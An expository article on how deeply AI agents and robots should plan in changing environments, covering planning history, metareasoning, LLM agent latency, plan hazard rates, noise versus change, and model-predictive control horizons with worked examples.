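# How Deeply an AI Agent Should Plan When Its Environment Is Volatile

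## The choice between thinking, acting and planning again

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Many agents plan before acting, which means they work out where different sequences of actions would lead and pick a good one. More planning usually finds a better sequence, but it also takes more time. In a volatile environment, which changes for reasons other than the agent's own actions, the plan may be out of date before the agent finishes making it. Researchers in AI and robotics have argued for decades about how much an agent should plan under those conditions, and agents built on large language models have revived the argument.

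A hospital courier robot with ten parcels for ten wards could visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose that five seconds of computing finds a 20-minute route and a full minute finds a 16-minute one. If no ward cancels its request, the extra 55 seconds are worthwhile because they shorten the route by four minutes. But when a ward cancels during that minute, the robot sets off with a stale plan, one made for a state of the world that has since changed, and drives to a ward that no longer needs a delivery. The robot could instead compute for less time, plan only the first two stops, or check for cancellations at every door and recompute. It could also skip planning a route and always head for the nearest ward on the list. Any of these might be the right design for some hospital.

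### The agent loop

The robot observes, plans, acts and then observes again. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, formalizes this loop. At each time step, the agent maps everything it has perceived so far to an action, and the environment's state changes according to the current state and that action. While the agent is still thinking, it outputs a null action. The state can change during those steps too, so an agent that thinks has in effect chosen to do nothing for a while.

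The standard mathematical model of the loop, the Markov decision process, leaves this out. A state is a description of everything relevant at one moment (the robot's position, its battery, the open requests). A reward is a number that scores what happens, such as a point for each parcel delivered, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. In notation:

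A Markov decision process $(S, A, P, R)$ consists of states $S$, actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $R(s, a)$.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The probabilities $P$ cover noise, such as a wheel that sometimes slips. They can also cover cancellations, if someone knows how often those happen and includes that rate. The model doesn't account for the time the agent spends computing, because the process stays in state $s$ until the agent picks $a$, however long that takes.

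*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares two agent loops in a few lines of code. In the usual loop, the agent observes, thinks until it is done and acts, and only then does the environment take a step. In the real-time loop, thinking has a time limit. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the program fills in a default, such as standing still or continuing in the same direction, and the environment steps anyway. A shorter limit puts the agent under more time pressure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a long enough limit, the real-time loop becomes the usual one. The textbook model, in which the world stands still while the agent thinks, is therefore the case with no time pressure.

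### Four settings

"How deeply to plan" covers four settings that a designer can adjust separately. *Lookahead depth* is how many steps into the future the agent considers, such as two stops or all ten. *Deliberation time* is how long it thinks before it acts, measured in seconds or, for a language model, in tokens (the word fragments it generates one after another). *Commitment length* is how many steps of a plan the agent carries out before it plans again. The *replanning trigger* is the event or rule that makes it drop or revise the current plan, such as a cancellation message or a blocked corridor.

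A chess program may spend minutes searching a dozen moves ahead, but it plays only one move before it waits for the reply and searches again. Its lookahead is deep and its commitment length is one. A car's navigation system plans across hundreds of kilometres in a moment, and the driver may follow that route for hours. Its trigger for replanning is a wrong turn or a traffic report. Both systems are deep planners, but that label is of little use to someone who wants to know how they handle unexpected changes.

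The settings constrain one another. An agent with four options at each step faces 1,024 possible sequences five steps deep and 1,048,576 ten steps deep, so doubling the lookahead makes an exhaustive search about a thousand times longer. Good search methods skip most of the sequences, but the growth usually stays steep. An agent that replans after every step doesn't need a trigger for replanning. Without a trigger, an agent that commits to many steps will carry them out even if the environment changes in the meantime.

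The form of the plan also matters. Wen and colleagues tested planning agents that wrote a list of actions and others that wrote a short program to choose actions based on what they observed at each step. An agent can follow such a program for longer before planning again, because the program already includes some responses to change. The programs helped in a road-crossing game with a simple algorithmic solution, but did worse than the lists in two games where good play was harder to write as code.

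### What thinking costs

In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz argued from medical decision-making that a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when the rough method is known to be inferior, because the patient's condition may change before the complete analysis is finished. The argument rests on the fact that exact reasoning with probabilities takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so faster hardware helps only a little. Horvitz therefore separated the value of the action that the reasoning recommends from the drawbacks of the reasoning itself. The value of computation is what more thinking adds to the first minus what it adds to the second. Delay is the obvious drawback, but Horvitz also counted the difficulty a physician may have in following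 how the machine reached its advice, which engineers easily forget.

Thinking also uses energy and money, even when the environment isn't changing. A mobile robot's computer often draws on the same battery as its wheels, and companies that sell access to language models generally charge by the token, so longer reasoning costs more.

An agent can also miss opportunities while it is busy carrying out a plan. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguishes opportunities from contingencies. For someone going to the kitchen for a pen, a shut door is a contingency, and a pen on a desk along the way is an opportunity. The pen is easier to miss than the door, and an agent that checks only whether its plan still works will walk past it. Opportunities are hard to write into a replanning trigger because almost anything might count as one.

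Replanning too often makes an agent's behavior unstable. Suppose the courier robot is halfway to one ward when a new estimate makes another look a few seconds better. It turns round, and then the next estimate favors the first ward again. The robot may deliver nothing even if each of its plans is sensible. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a limited agent needs plans partly so that it doesn't have to keep reconsidering what it has already decided. Researchers later ran experiments in a simulated world called Tileworld to try to measure how firmly an agent should keep to its plans.

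### The dispute over plans in the 1980s

The early planning robots worked in surroundings that rarely changed. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed the best known of them, Shakey, in the late 1960s. It sensed its surroundings and built a model of them, which a planner then used to search for a sequence of actions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, described the plans of the period as linear sequences for a single robot with a single goal "in static environments", and suggested ways to relax those limits. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, reviewed Shakey and similar robots at Stanford University and in Toulouse, and found that none had ever moved on to a busy world. Shakey's experimenters had a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Only the sun moved around the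 Stanford University robot, yet the shifting shadows were enough to make it lose track of its position.

These designers did not expect every plan to work. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a program that carried out only the parts of a plan that the task still required, and repeated parts where necessary. The main weakness was the gap between sensing and acting. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two failures. The world could change during planning and invalidate the plan, or a step could have an unexpected result and leave the robot carrying out later steps in the wrong situation. Roboticists recognized the second failure when a researcher had to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop.

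But deep planning was only part of the reason the early robots were slow. By Brooks's account, they spent much of their computing time on perception and on building the model, and relatively little on planning. A robot with the same cameras and no lookahead would also have been slow.

In the mid-1980s, several groups challenged the assumption that activity comes from making plans and executing them. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman) dates the challenge to 1985 and says the field had taken that assumption for granted until then. The new approach was called "reactive", which Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, defined as responding to changes as they happen. Her definition excluded a robot that followed its program without checking the effects. Brooks went furthest, with a subsumption architecture that had no plan anywhere. It stacked simple circuits that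 ran from sensors to motors, and some circuits could override others. Robots of this type moved briskly around the laboratory while planning robots were still computing.

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued for deciding afresh at every moment instead of following a plan. Their program did this in a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. They objected when some readers took this to mean that the program did not look ahead. When no cube lines up with the bee, for example, the penguin has to kick one cube so that it stops against another, and then kick it at the bee. This takes lookahead but no commitment to all the steps. Pengi made its decisions with a fixed logic circuit, so the designers had done most of the deliberating in advance. Agre and Chapman disliked the common fix for the older approach, in which a robot follows its plan until something fails and then calls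 the planner again, and compared it to a driver who steers only after a collision.

Doing the thinking in advance also has drawbacks. A reactive policy, which maps observations directly to actions with no search, needs a suitable response for every situation, and twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million situations. Gat adds that a robot often cannot tell which situation it is in. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off at an angle, and a robot that remembered detecting the wall a moment ago would do better than one that relied on the current reading. There is no recorded case of the most ambitious subsumption robot, a soda-can collector called Herbert, completing its whole task without a fault.

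Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at much the same compromise, which combined a fast control loop, a slow planner running as a separate process, and a layer between them that chose which behaviour to run. The robot could switch behaviour several times before the planner returned an answer. Gat built one of these systems and is not a neutral judge, but the convergence is some evidence in the design's favour. Brooks thought such hybrids only slightly extended the limits of the reasoning component.

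Later evidence also counted against weighing every goal continuously. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* simulated an animal that had to feed, escape predators and find mates in a fast-changing world. An agent that attended to one priority at a time, but could be interrupted by urgent ones, outperformed the best earlier design, which evaluated all its goals continuously. Bryson's agent was reactive, with short fixed sequences built in by hand, so the result favours some persistence but provides little evidence about long plans.

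### Managing one's own thinking

Researchers have also asked when planning is worth the time and effort it takes. Russell and Subramanian trace this question to the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, and who studied agents that search only until they find an option that is good enough. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that the definition of a rational choice should account for the time and effort spent deliberating. In the late 1980s, Horvitz, and Russell with Eric Wefald, developed methods for a program to estimate whether further computation was likely to be worthwhile. Deciding what to think about, and for how long, is called metareasoning.

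Metareasoning runs into a regress because it takes time too. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. They instead judge the whole program, calling it bounded-optimal if no other program does better on the same machine in the same environment. A designer can then fix some of the four settings in advance and let the agent adjust the others as it runs, but the benefit of adjusting them must outweigh the time it takes.

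### Why language models reopened the question

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly through tools or commands and sees the results. Developers have mostly trained such agents on work like coding and mathematics, where nothing changes until the agent acts and, as Schneider and colleagues put it, "time is frozen". The models have also learned to reason at length before each action. At 50 tokens a second, 8,000 tokens of reasoning take about 160 seconds. In that time, a shop can sell its last ticket or a colleague can edit the file the agent is working on.

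Much like Shakey, the LLM agent plans from a picture of the world that may be out of date, but now the reasoning itself causes much of the delay. In the ordinary set-up, a new observation reaches the model only after it has acted, so nothing that happens during the 160 seconds can change its conclusion. Designers can cap the reasoning or fix a ratio of thinking to acting, but Schneider and colleagues object that the right amount varies from one moment to the next. They argue that an agent should answer fast when delay does a lot of harm and think longer when the likely gain exceeds what it will miss.

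## Identifying and measuring the kind of change the agent faces

The harm from a delay depends on what is changing and how fast. People use "volatile" for at least five different situations, and a setting that helps in one can hurt in another.

### Five situations that look alike

Noise is random variation in the results of actions while the rules of the environment stay the same, such as when the courier robot's wheels slip on a wet floor. It is no reason for the agent to think less, because the chance of a slip stays the same while it thinks. But slips add up over a long list of actions, so an agent that follows a bare list should commit to fewer steps at a time. The agent could also work out a policy, which gives it a response to every outcome in advance. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, note that once an agent has a policy, deciding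 what to do is trivial. It needs no new plan after a slip, and its replanning trigger can ignore ordinary slips. The drawback of any reactive policy is the number of states it has to cover. In their version of Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and disappear, a 4×4 grid has about a million states and a 7×7 grid has about 10<sup>16</sup>.

Events that occur while the agent thinks, such as a cancellation during route planning, are a reason to shorten deliberation. They also call for a check, just before the first step, that the starting conditions still hold. In a Snake game that Wen and colleagues ran, a planning agent hit a wall because the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned.

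Sometimes the rules or rewards change gradually and permanently. The hospital's lifts may get slower over several months. They barely change during a single route, which takes minutes, so the robot can spend as long planning as before. But its model of the lifts is now wrong, and the error grows with every step it predicts, so it should use a shorter lookahead until it has relearned the model. A persistent gap between predicted and actual times should trigger relearning as well as replanning, since a new plan from the old model would rely on the same wrong times.

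Other agents may adapt to what the agent does. If the robot takes the east lift at 9:00 every morning, porters may start taking it at 8:55. The robot then needs enough lookahead to include their likely responses, as a chess program does, but a short commitment length in case they respond differently. Its past data also become less useful, because how often porters disrupted the old route is a poor guide to how often they will disrupt a new one.

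Poor observation can make a static environment seem to change. In one of Simari and Parsons's designs, the agent sees only a 7×7 window centered on itself. When it steps north, holes at the southern edge drop out of view, and when it steps back, they seem to have just appeared. The agent should look more often and remember what it saw, since thinking less would not help. Its trigger should require a second reading unless even a short delay is dangerous. The agent can still commit to many steps if it keeps observing as it carries them out.

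Several kinds of change often occur together. Simari and Parsons summarize earlier experiments in which Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's performance depended on how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had and how likely its actions were to work. A designer who records failures from all three causes as "plan failed" can't tell which setting to adjust.

### Speed relative to the agent

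How fast an environment changes matters only relative to how fast the agent plans and acts. A cancellation every ten minutes is frequent for a hospital robot that spends five minutes planning, but not for one that plans in a second. If the hospital, the robot's computer and its wheels all ran at half speed, each cancellation would arrive at the same point in the robot's reasoning or route as before, so the same settings would be best.

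Classical simulations express this ratio as *dynamism*, which Simari and Parsons define as the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent. They define planning cost as the number of steps the agent spends building a plan. With a dynamism of 4 and a planning cost of 2, the world takes 8 steps before the agent makes its first move.

Wen and colleagues measure how fast an environment changes relative to a language model by counting the tokens the model can generate between changes. Their environments advance once every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, so a lower number means a faster world. They count tokens instead of seconds because generation time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, which makes the results independent of the hardware. A designer can place a real task on this scale by multiplying the model's speed by the time between changes. If a web page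 changes every ten seconds, a model that runs at 50 tokens a second can generate 500 tokens per update, which is an eighth of the allowance in their hardest setting. At 400 tokens a second, it could generate 4,000. Network delays and slow tools use up some of the ten seconds, so the real allowance is smaller.

Faster computing speeds up only part of what an agent does. A courier robot that thinks for one minute and drives for 16 is exposed to cancellations for 17 minutes, and an infinitely fast computer would only reduce that to 16.

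### The hazard rate of a plan

The *hazard rate* of a plan is the chance per unit of time that one of the assumptions it still needs will fail, given that all of them have held so far. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes the hazard rate as the counterpart of volatility in problems where the world changes in jumps.

A designer can estimate it from the agent's logs. For each plan, the log should show when the agent made the observations behind the plan, when the plan ended, and whether it ended because a needed assumption failed. The time from observation to end is the plan's exposure. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the total exposure of all plans, including those that finished without trouble:

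$$h = \frac{\text{number of invalidated plans}}{\text{total exposure}}$$

Suppose the courier robot logs 12 invalidated plans in 400 minutes of exposure. The hazard rate is 12/400 = 0.03 per minute. If this rate is constant, the chance that a plan is still valid after $t$ minutes is $e^{-0.03t}$. The mean life of a plan is 1/0.03, or about 33 minutes, and its half-life is 0.693/0.03, or about 23 minutes. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few plans would last a very long time if the robot kept them.

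At this rate, a minute of thinking carries a 3% risk that the plan goes stale before the robot moves. The minute can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the extra computing shortened the route by four minutes, so it cuts the total time in which the plan could go stale from about 20 minutes to 17. This raises the chance that the plan stays valid to the end from 55% to 60%.

Averaging the lives of only the plans that failed makes plans seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose the 400 minutes consist of 34 plans that ran for their full ten minutes and 12 that failed after five minutes on average. The failed plans alone give a mean life of five minutes, while dividing all 400 minutes by the 12 failures gives 33. Recording a failure when the robot discovers it, rather than when it happens, makes the hazard look lower than it is. If the robot learns of a cancellation only at the ward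 door, for example, the log adds the wasted drive to the exposure. A plan that the robot dropped for a better one should add its minutes to the exposure but not count as a failure.

Twelve failures are also too few to estimate the hazard precisely. The usual 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, so the true hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.052 per minute, and the mean life from 19 to 65 minutes. Even a log with no failures in 400 minutes would be compatible with a hazard of up to about 0.0075 per minute.

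The hazard rate depends on the plan as well as on the hospital. When assumptions fail independently, their hazards add. A plan that relies on ten assumptions, each with a hazard of 0.003 per minute, has a total hazard of 0.03 per minute, while a plan that relies on only two of them has a hazard of 0.006. An estimate from ten-stop routes will therefore be too high for two-stop routes.

### When failures cluster

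A constant hazard means that a plan made half an hour ago is no more likely to fail in the next minute than a new one, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The hazard for the courier robot's plans isn't quite constant, because each delivery leaves one fewer ward that could cancel, but that may not matter much for a rough estimate.

Clustered failures are a bigger problem. Suppose all 12 failures came during 40 minutes of exposure while doctors were on their ward rounds, and none came in the other 360 minutes. The hazard during the rounds was 0.3 per minute, ten times the average. A plan made then lasted just over three minutes on average, and a robot that thought for a minute had a 26% chance of producing a stale plan. A robot tuned to the average of 0.03 would think for too long during the rounds and might hurry unnecessarily during the rest of the day.

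To check whether the hazard is constant, the designer can divide the exposure into equal windows and count the failures in each. With a constant hazard, the variance of the counts should be close to their mean. Here, ten windows of 40 minutes have a mean of 1.2 failures and a variance of about 13, which suggests that the hazard varies. The designer could then estimate a separate hazard for each time of day, or for each condition that seems to cause failures. Each estimate would be less certain because it would use fewer failures, so it makes sense to split the log only where there is a likely cause for the difference.

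### Variation budgets

A hazard rate counts failures but doesn't measure how large the changes behind them were. Theorists who study non-stationary decision problems, in which the rules or rewards change over time, usually limit the total amount of change instead. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, consider a gambler who chooses one of $K$ slot machines in each of $T$ rounds while the average payouts change. If $\mu_t^k$ is the average payout of machine $k$ in round $t$, the *variation budget* $V_T$ is an upper limit on the total change:

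$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k \right| \le V_T$$

Each round adds the largest change in any machine's payout to the total. A single drop of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as fifty drops of 0.01.

The gambler's regret is the difference between their expected winnings and those of someone who always knows which machine is currently best. The paper proves that, with $K$ machines, no strategy can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than $(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$, and it gives a strategy that comes close to this limit. Making the variation budget $V_T$ eight times larger doubles the unavoidable regret. If $V_T$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, so does the regret, and the gambler's average result never catches up with the best possible one.

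Later work extended the idea to Markov decision processes, where an action also affects which state comes next. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such guarantee for the general case, where both rewards and transition probabilities can change, gradually or abruptly. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses separate budgets for changes in rewards and changes in transition probabilities. In practice, the budget is hard to know. The basic guarantee in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires the designer to know the budget, or an upper limit on it, in advance, though the paper also describes a way to relax this requirement.

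A variation budget also leaves out much of what a planner needs to know. It doesn't specify when changes happen. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 3 that can be spread over the whole run or used up in the first third. It also counts large changes to a machine that would never be worth playing. The version in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares each step of an episode with the same step of the next episode, and sets no limit on differences within an episode. If an episode is one day at the hospital, corridors that jam every morning and clear every afternoon use none of the budget. These models also measure time in decisions, so they can't represent a change that happens while the agent is still making one. A variation budget is more useful for deciding how quickly to discard old data than how long to trust a plan.

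Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting. Averaging over many past observations reduces the effect of noise, but some of those observations may have been made before the environment changed.

### Telling noise from change

The right response to an unexpected event depends on its cause. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. If a broken-down lorry caused the delay, the driver should take the same route tomorrow. If new road works caused it, the driver should consider another route, even if the delay was equally long.

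The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, makes this exact. After each measurement, it moves its estimate part of the way toward the new value. Piray and Daw give that fraction, the *learning rate*, as

$$\alpha = \frac{w + v}{w + v + s}$$

where $w$ is the current uncertainty about the quantity, $v$ is how much it tends to change between measurements, and $s$ is the amount of noise, all expressed as variances. Suppose the courier robot expects to wait 60 seconds for a lift and waits 120. With $w = 1$, $v = 1$ and $s = 2$, the learning rate is 0.5 and the new estimate is 90 seconds. If $v$ is 7 instead, the learning rate rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 108. If $v$ stays at 1 and $s$ is 8, the learning rate falls to 0.2 and the estimate is only 72.

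Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust in this way. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the color that was correct 80% of the time switched every 30 or 40 trials. People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, and their learning rates were close to those of an ideal statistical learner. Even that learner needed more than 15 trials after the first switch to establish that a change had occurred.

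The experiment didn't vary noise separately, so it couldn't show whether people distinguish noise from change. Piray and Daw explain that the two are hard to tell apart because both make outcomes more variable. However, change makes successive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. If the lift is slow five times in a row, something has probably changed. If it is slow, fast, slow and fast again, the robot should keep its old estimate.

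Later experiments varied both change and noise. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when wind scattered the bags more. But 349 of them responded to noise as if it were change, and 315 did the reverse. Pulcu and Browning's 70 participants adjusted to change but not consistently to noise. When little was changing, more noise made them learn faster, though it should have made them learn slower. The instructions may explain why the results differed. Fang and Piray told people that the bird and the wind were separate causes, whereas Pulcu and Browning's participants had to work out the cause from the pattern of outcomes.

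These experiments measured how people revise estimates, not when they replan, but a replanning trigger also has to distinguish change from noise. A trigger that fires after any large surprise will treat noise as change. One that waits for several errors in the same direction will raise fewer false alarms, but the agent will follow a stale plan for longer. A direct report of the cause, such as a notice that a lift is out of service, avoids the wait.

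## Choosing how far ahead to look

Each extra step of lookahead adds a prediction to the agent's plan, and in a volatile environment the distant predictions are usually the least reliable. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead avoids relying on them but misses later consequences. The right depth depends on how quickly predictions lose accuracy and how long consequences take to appear.

### Model-predictive control

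Model-predictive control (MPC) is a common way to plan over a limited lookahead. Engineers use it for robots, power systems and the cooling of data centers. At every time step, the controller goes through the same loop:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It uses a model to predict what different sequences of $H$ actions would lead to.
3. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It carries out the first action and discards the rest.
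5. It observes the new state and starts again, still looking $H$ steps ahead.

The lookahead depth is $H$ and the commitment length is one, though some versions carry out several steps or wait for an event before replanning. With $H = 3$, the courier robot plans three stops, drives to the first, and then plans the next three from there.

In step 3, the controller minimizes

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} c_k(x_k, u_k) + V(x_{t+H})$$

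where $x_k$ is the predicted state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action and $c_k$ is the cost of that step. The last term, $V$, is the *terminal value*, an estimate of what everything after the lookahead will cost.

Without a terminal value, a short lookahead can fail even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the robot has enough charge for ten stops but plans only three ahead, and driving to the charger uses as much charge as four stops. A three-stop plan is always quicker without the detour, so the robot keeps leaving it out until it has too little charge to reach the charger. Replanning at each stop doesn't help, because each new plan also ignores the charge needed after its third stop. A terminal value that penalizes ending the three stops with a low battery would fix the problem without a longer lookahead.

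The terminal value has to reflect the longer term, though. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, set it to the long-run cost the system would have if every cost weight stayed at its highest allowed value, which guarantees that the controller brings the system back after a disturbance. Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, simulated a controller whose terminal value accounted for only the next target position. When the lookahead covered a tenth of the run, the controller performed unusually poorly in runs of 60 to 120 steps. Nguyen suspects that it prepared for the next target and was then badly placed when the target's path turned.

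Terminal values can also come from experience. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) models people and animals as planning a few steps and then relying on habit, a stored average of the rewards that followed similar choices. Each extra step of planning moves the habit estimate further into the future, where it counts for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, the habit estimate contributes 81% of its original variance to a two-step plan and 74% to a three-step plan.

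Sezener and colleagues point out that habits are unreliable in a changing environment. An agent that shortens its lookahead relies less on distant predictions and more on its terminal value, which can also become outdated. If the hospital moves the charger, the robot will keep heading toward the wrong corridor because of its old terminal value. A shorter lookahead helps only if the terminal value stays more accurate than the predictions it replaces.

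### Weighing the two errors

A simple formula shows how the two errors trade off. As an illustration, suppose that an agent that looks $H$ steps ahead loses

$$L(H) = 10(0.9^H) + dH$$

points compared with a perfect plan. The first term is the loss from consequences beyond the lookahead. It starts at 10 points, and each extra step removes a tenth of what remains. The second term is the damage from unreliable predictions, at $d$ points per step. More volatility means a higher $d$.

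| Damage per step, $d$ | Best $H$ | Loss at $H = 7$ | Loss at $H = 22$ | Loss at $H = 44$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 44 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | about 22 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | about 7 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 22.1 |

Setting the slope of $L$ to zero gives the best depth, $H = \ln(1.054/d)/0.105$. Making $d$ ten times larger reduces the best depth by about 22 steps, and doubling $d$ reduces it by six or seven, whatever the starting value of $d$. If the damage is proportional to volatility, the best depth falls roughly with the logarithm of volatility. Once $d$ exceeds about 1.05, the agent does best with no lookahead.

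A designer who doesn't know $d$ could choose to look 22 steps ahead, which is at most 3.7 points worse than the best depth for each of the three values of $d$. Looking 44 steps ahead could be almost 14 points worse than the best depth.

These numbers depend on the assumed shape of the two terms. If prediction errors compounded, so that the damage was $dH^2$ instead of $dH$, the best depth for $d = 0.01$ would be 13 instead of 44.

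### How the best horizon depends on the model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies the same trade-off in Markov decision processes. It controls the lookahead with a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.9 means about 10 steps and 0.99 about 100. The planner can use a smaller $\gamma$ than $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the discount factor used to evaluate its plan.

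Their planner knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from $n$ observations of each action in each state. It then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value it loses compared with the truly best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

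where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of looking less far than the task requires, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of planning with an inexact model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

The second term contains $|\Pi_\gamma|$, the number of policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ there is normally only one, which chooses the action with the largest immediate reward in every state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the number grows to at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, as long as some states offer better rewards than others. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to overfit, which means picking a policy that looks good only because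 of chance patterns in the data.

The bound is too loose for choosing a depth. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term alone allows a loss of $90R_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$. Jiang and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, and judged its plans using a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but never went above about 0.65, which is a horizon of roughly three steps. However, each action in these problems led at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice probably faded quickly, and a three-step horizon would do worse in problems where the effects last.

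These problems didn't change over time, and the model was inaccurate only because it came from limited data. But the bound also supports shortening the lookahead after a change such as the slower hospital lifts. If the robot has to discard three quarters of its observations, $n$ falls to a quarter of its previous value and the square root in the second term roughly doubles.

Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which means planning with one part of the data and scoring the result on another. This came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ at every data size. In a changing environment, a random split would mix old and new data in both parts, so it would make more sense to score the plans on the most recent data.

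Poor observation can also favor a shorter horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged states so that the agent couldn't tell them apart. As they merged more states, the agent could find the best policy without looking as far ahead. When all ten states looked the same, it needed to consider only the immediate reward.

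In another experiment, 150 agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different amounts of sensor noise and different discount factors, which set how far ahead each agent looked. Without noise, the longest horizon was best. With moderate noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise every agent failed. The agents learned reactive policies, which don't plan ahead when acting, so the result applies to the horizon used in training.

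### How regret falls with the horizon

Control theorists measure the benefit of lookahead by *dynamic regret*, the difference between a controller's total cost and the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the whole future. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, consider systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. They assume that the controller knows $A$ and $B$, that costs are quadratic (being twice as far off target costs four times as much), that the controller can stabilize the system, and that it has exact predictions of the next $k$ disturbances.

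Under these assumptions, the benefit of each extra prediction shrinks exponentially as the lookahead grows. For a run of $T$ steps, MPC needs only on the order of $\log T$ predictions to keep its total regret below a constant, so doubling the length of the run adds a fixed number of steps to the lookahead. This is close to the best any method can do, even if an adversary chooses the disturbances.

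*Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) extends the logarithmic result to systems whose dynamics change over time, again assuming exact predictions. Change alone therefore doesn't require a shorter lookahead if the controller can predict it.

Zhang and colleagues allow errors in the predicted disturbances but still assume the controller knows the system and the upcoming costs exactly. Their limit on regret has one part that falls exponentially with the length of the lookahead and another that grows with the prediction errors. They conclude that a controller should look far ahead when disturbances are large but roughly predictable, and less far when disturbances are mild and predictions poor. The robot should therefore look further ahead for a tram that crosses its route on a timetable than for pedestrians who step out at random.

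The second part of the limit also suggests that the $dH$ term in the illustration overstates the damage from looking further ahead in such systems. An error in a prediction $k$ steps ahead has a weight of about $\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is less than 1. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the errors are equally large at every distance, their combined effect is at most ten times that of the first. The damage therefore levels off instead of growing by the same amount with every step. This happens because the controller keeps correcting its course, so predictions about the distant future have little influence on its current action.

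Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, extended the analysis to errors in the model itself and to nonlinear systems with constraints. The guarantee applies only if errors in the predicted dynamics or costs are small enough, though errors in predicted disturbances can be any size in the linear case.

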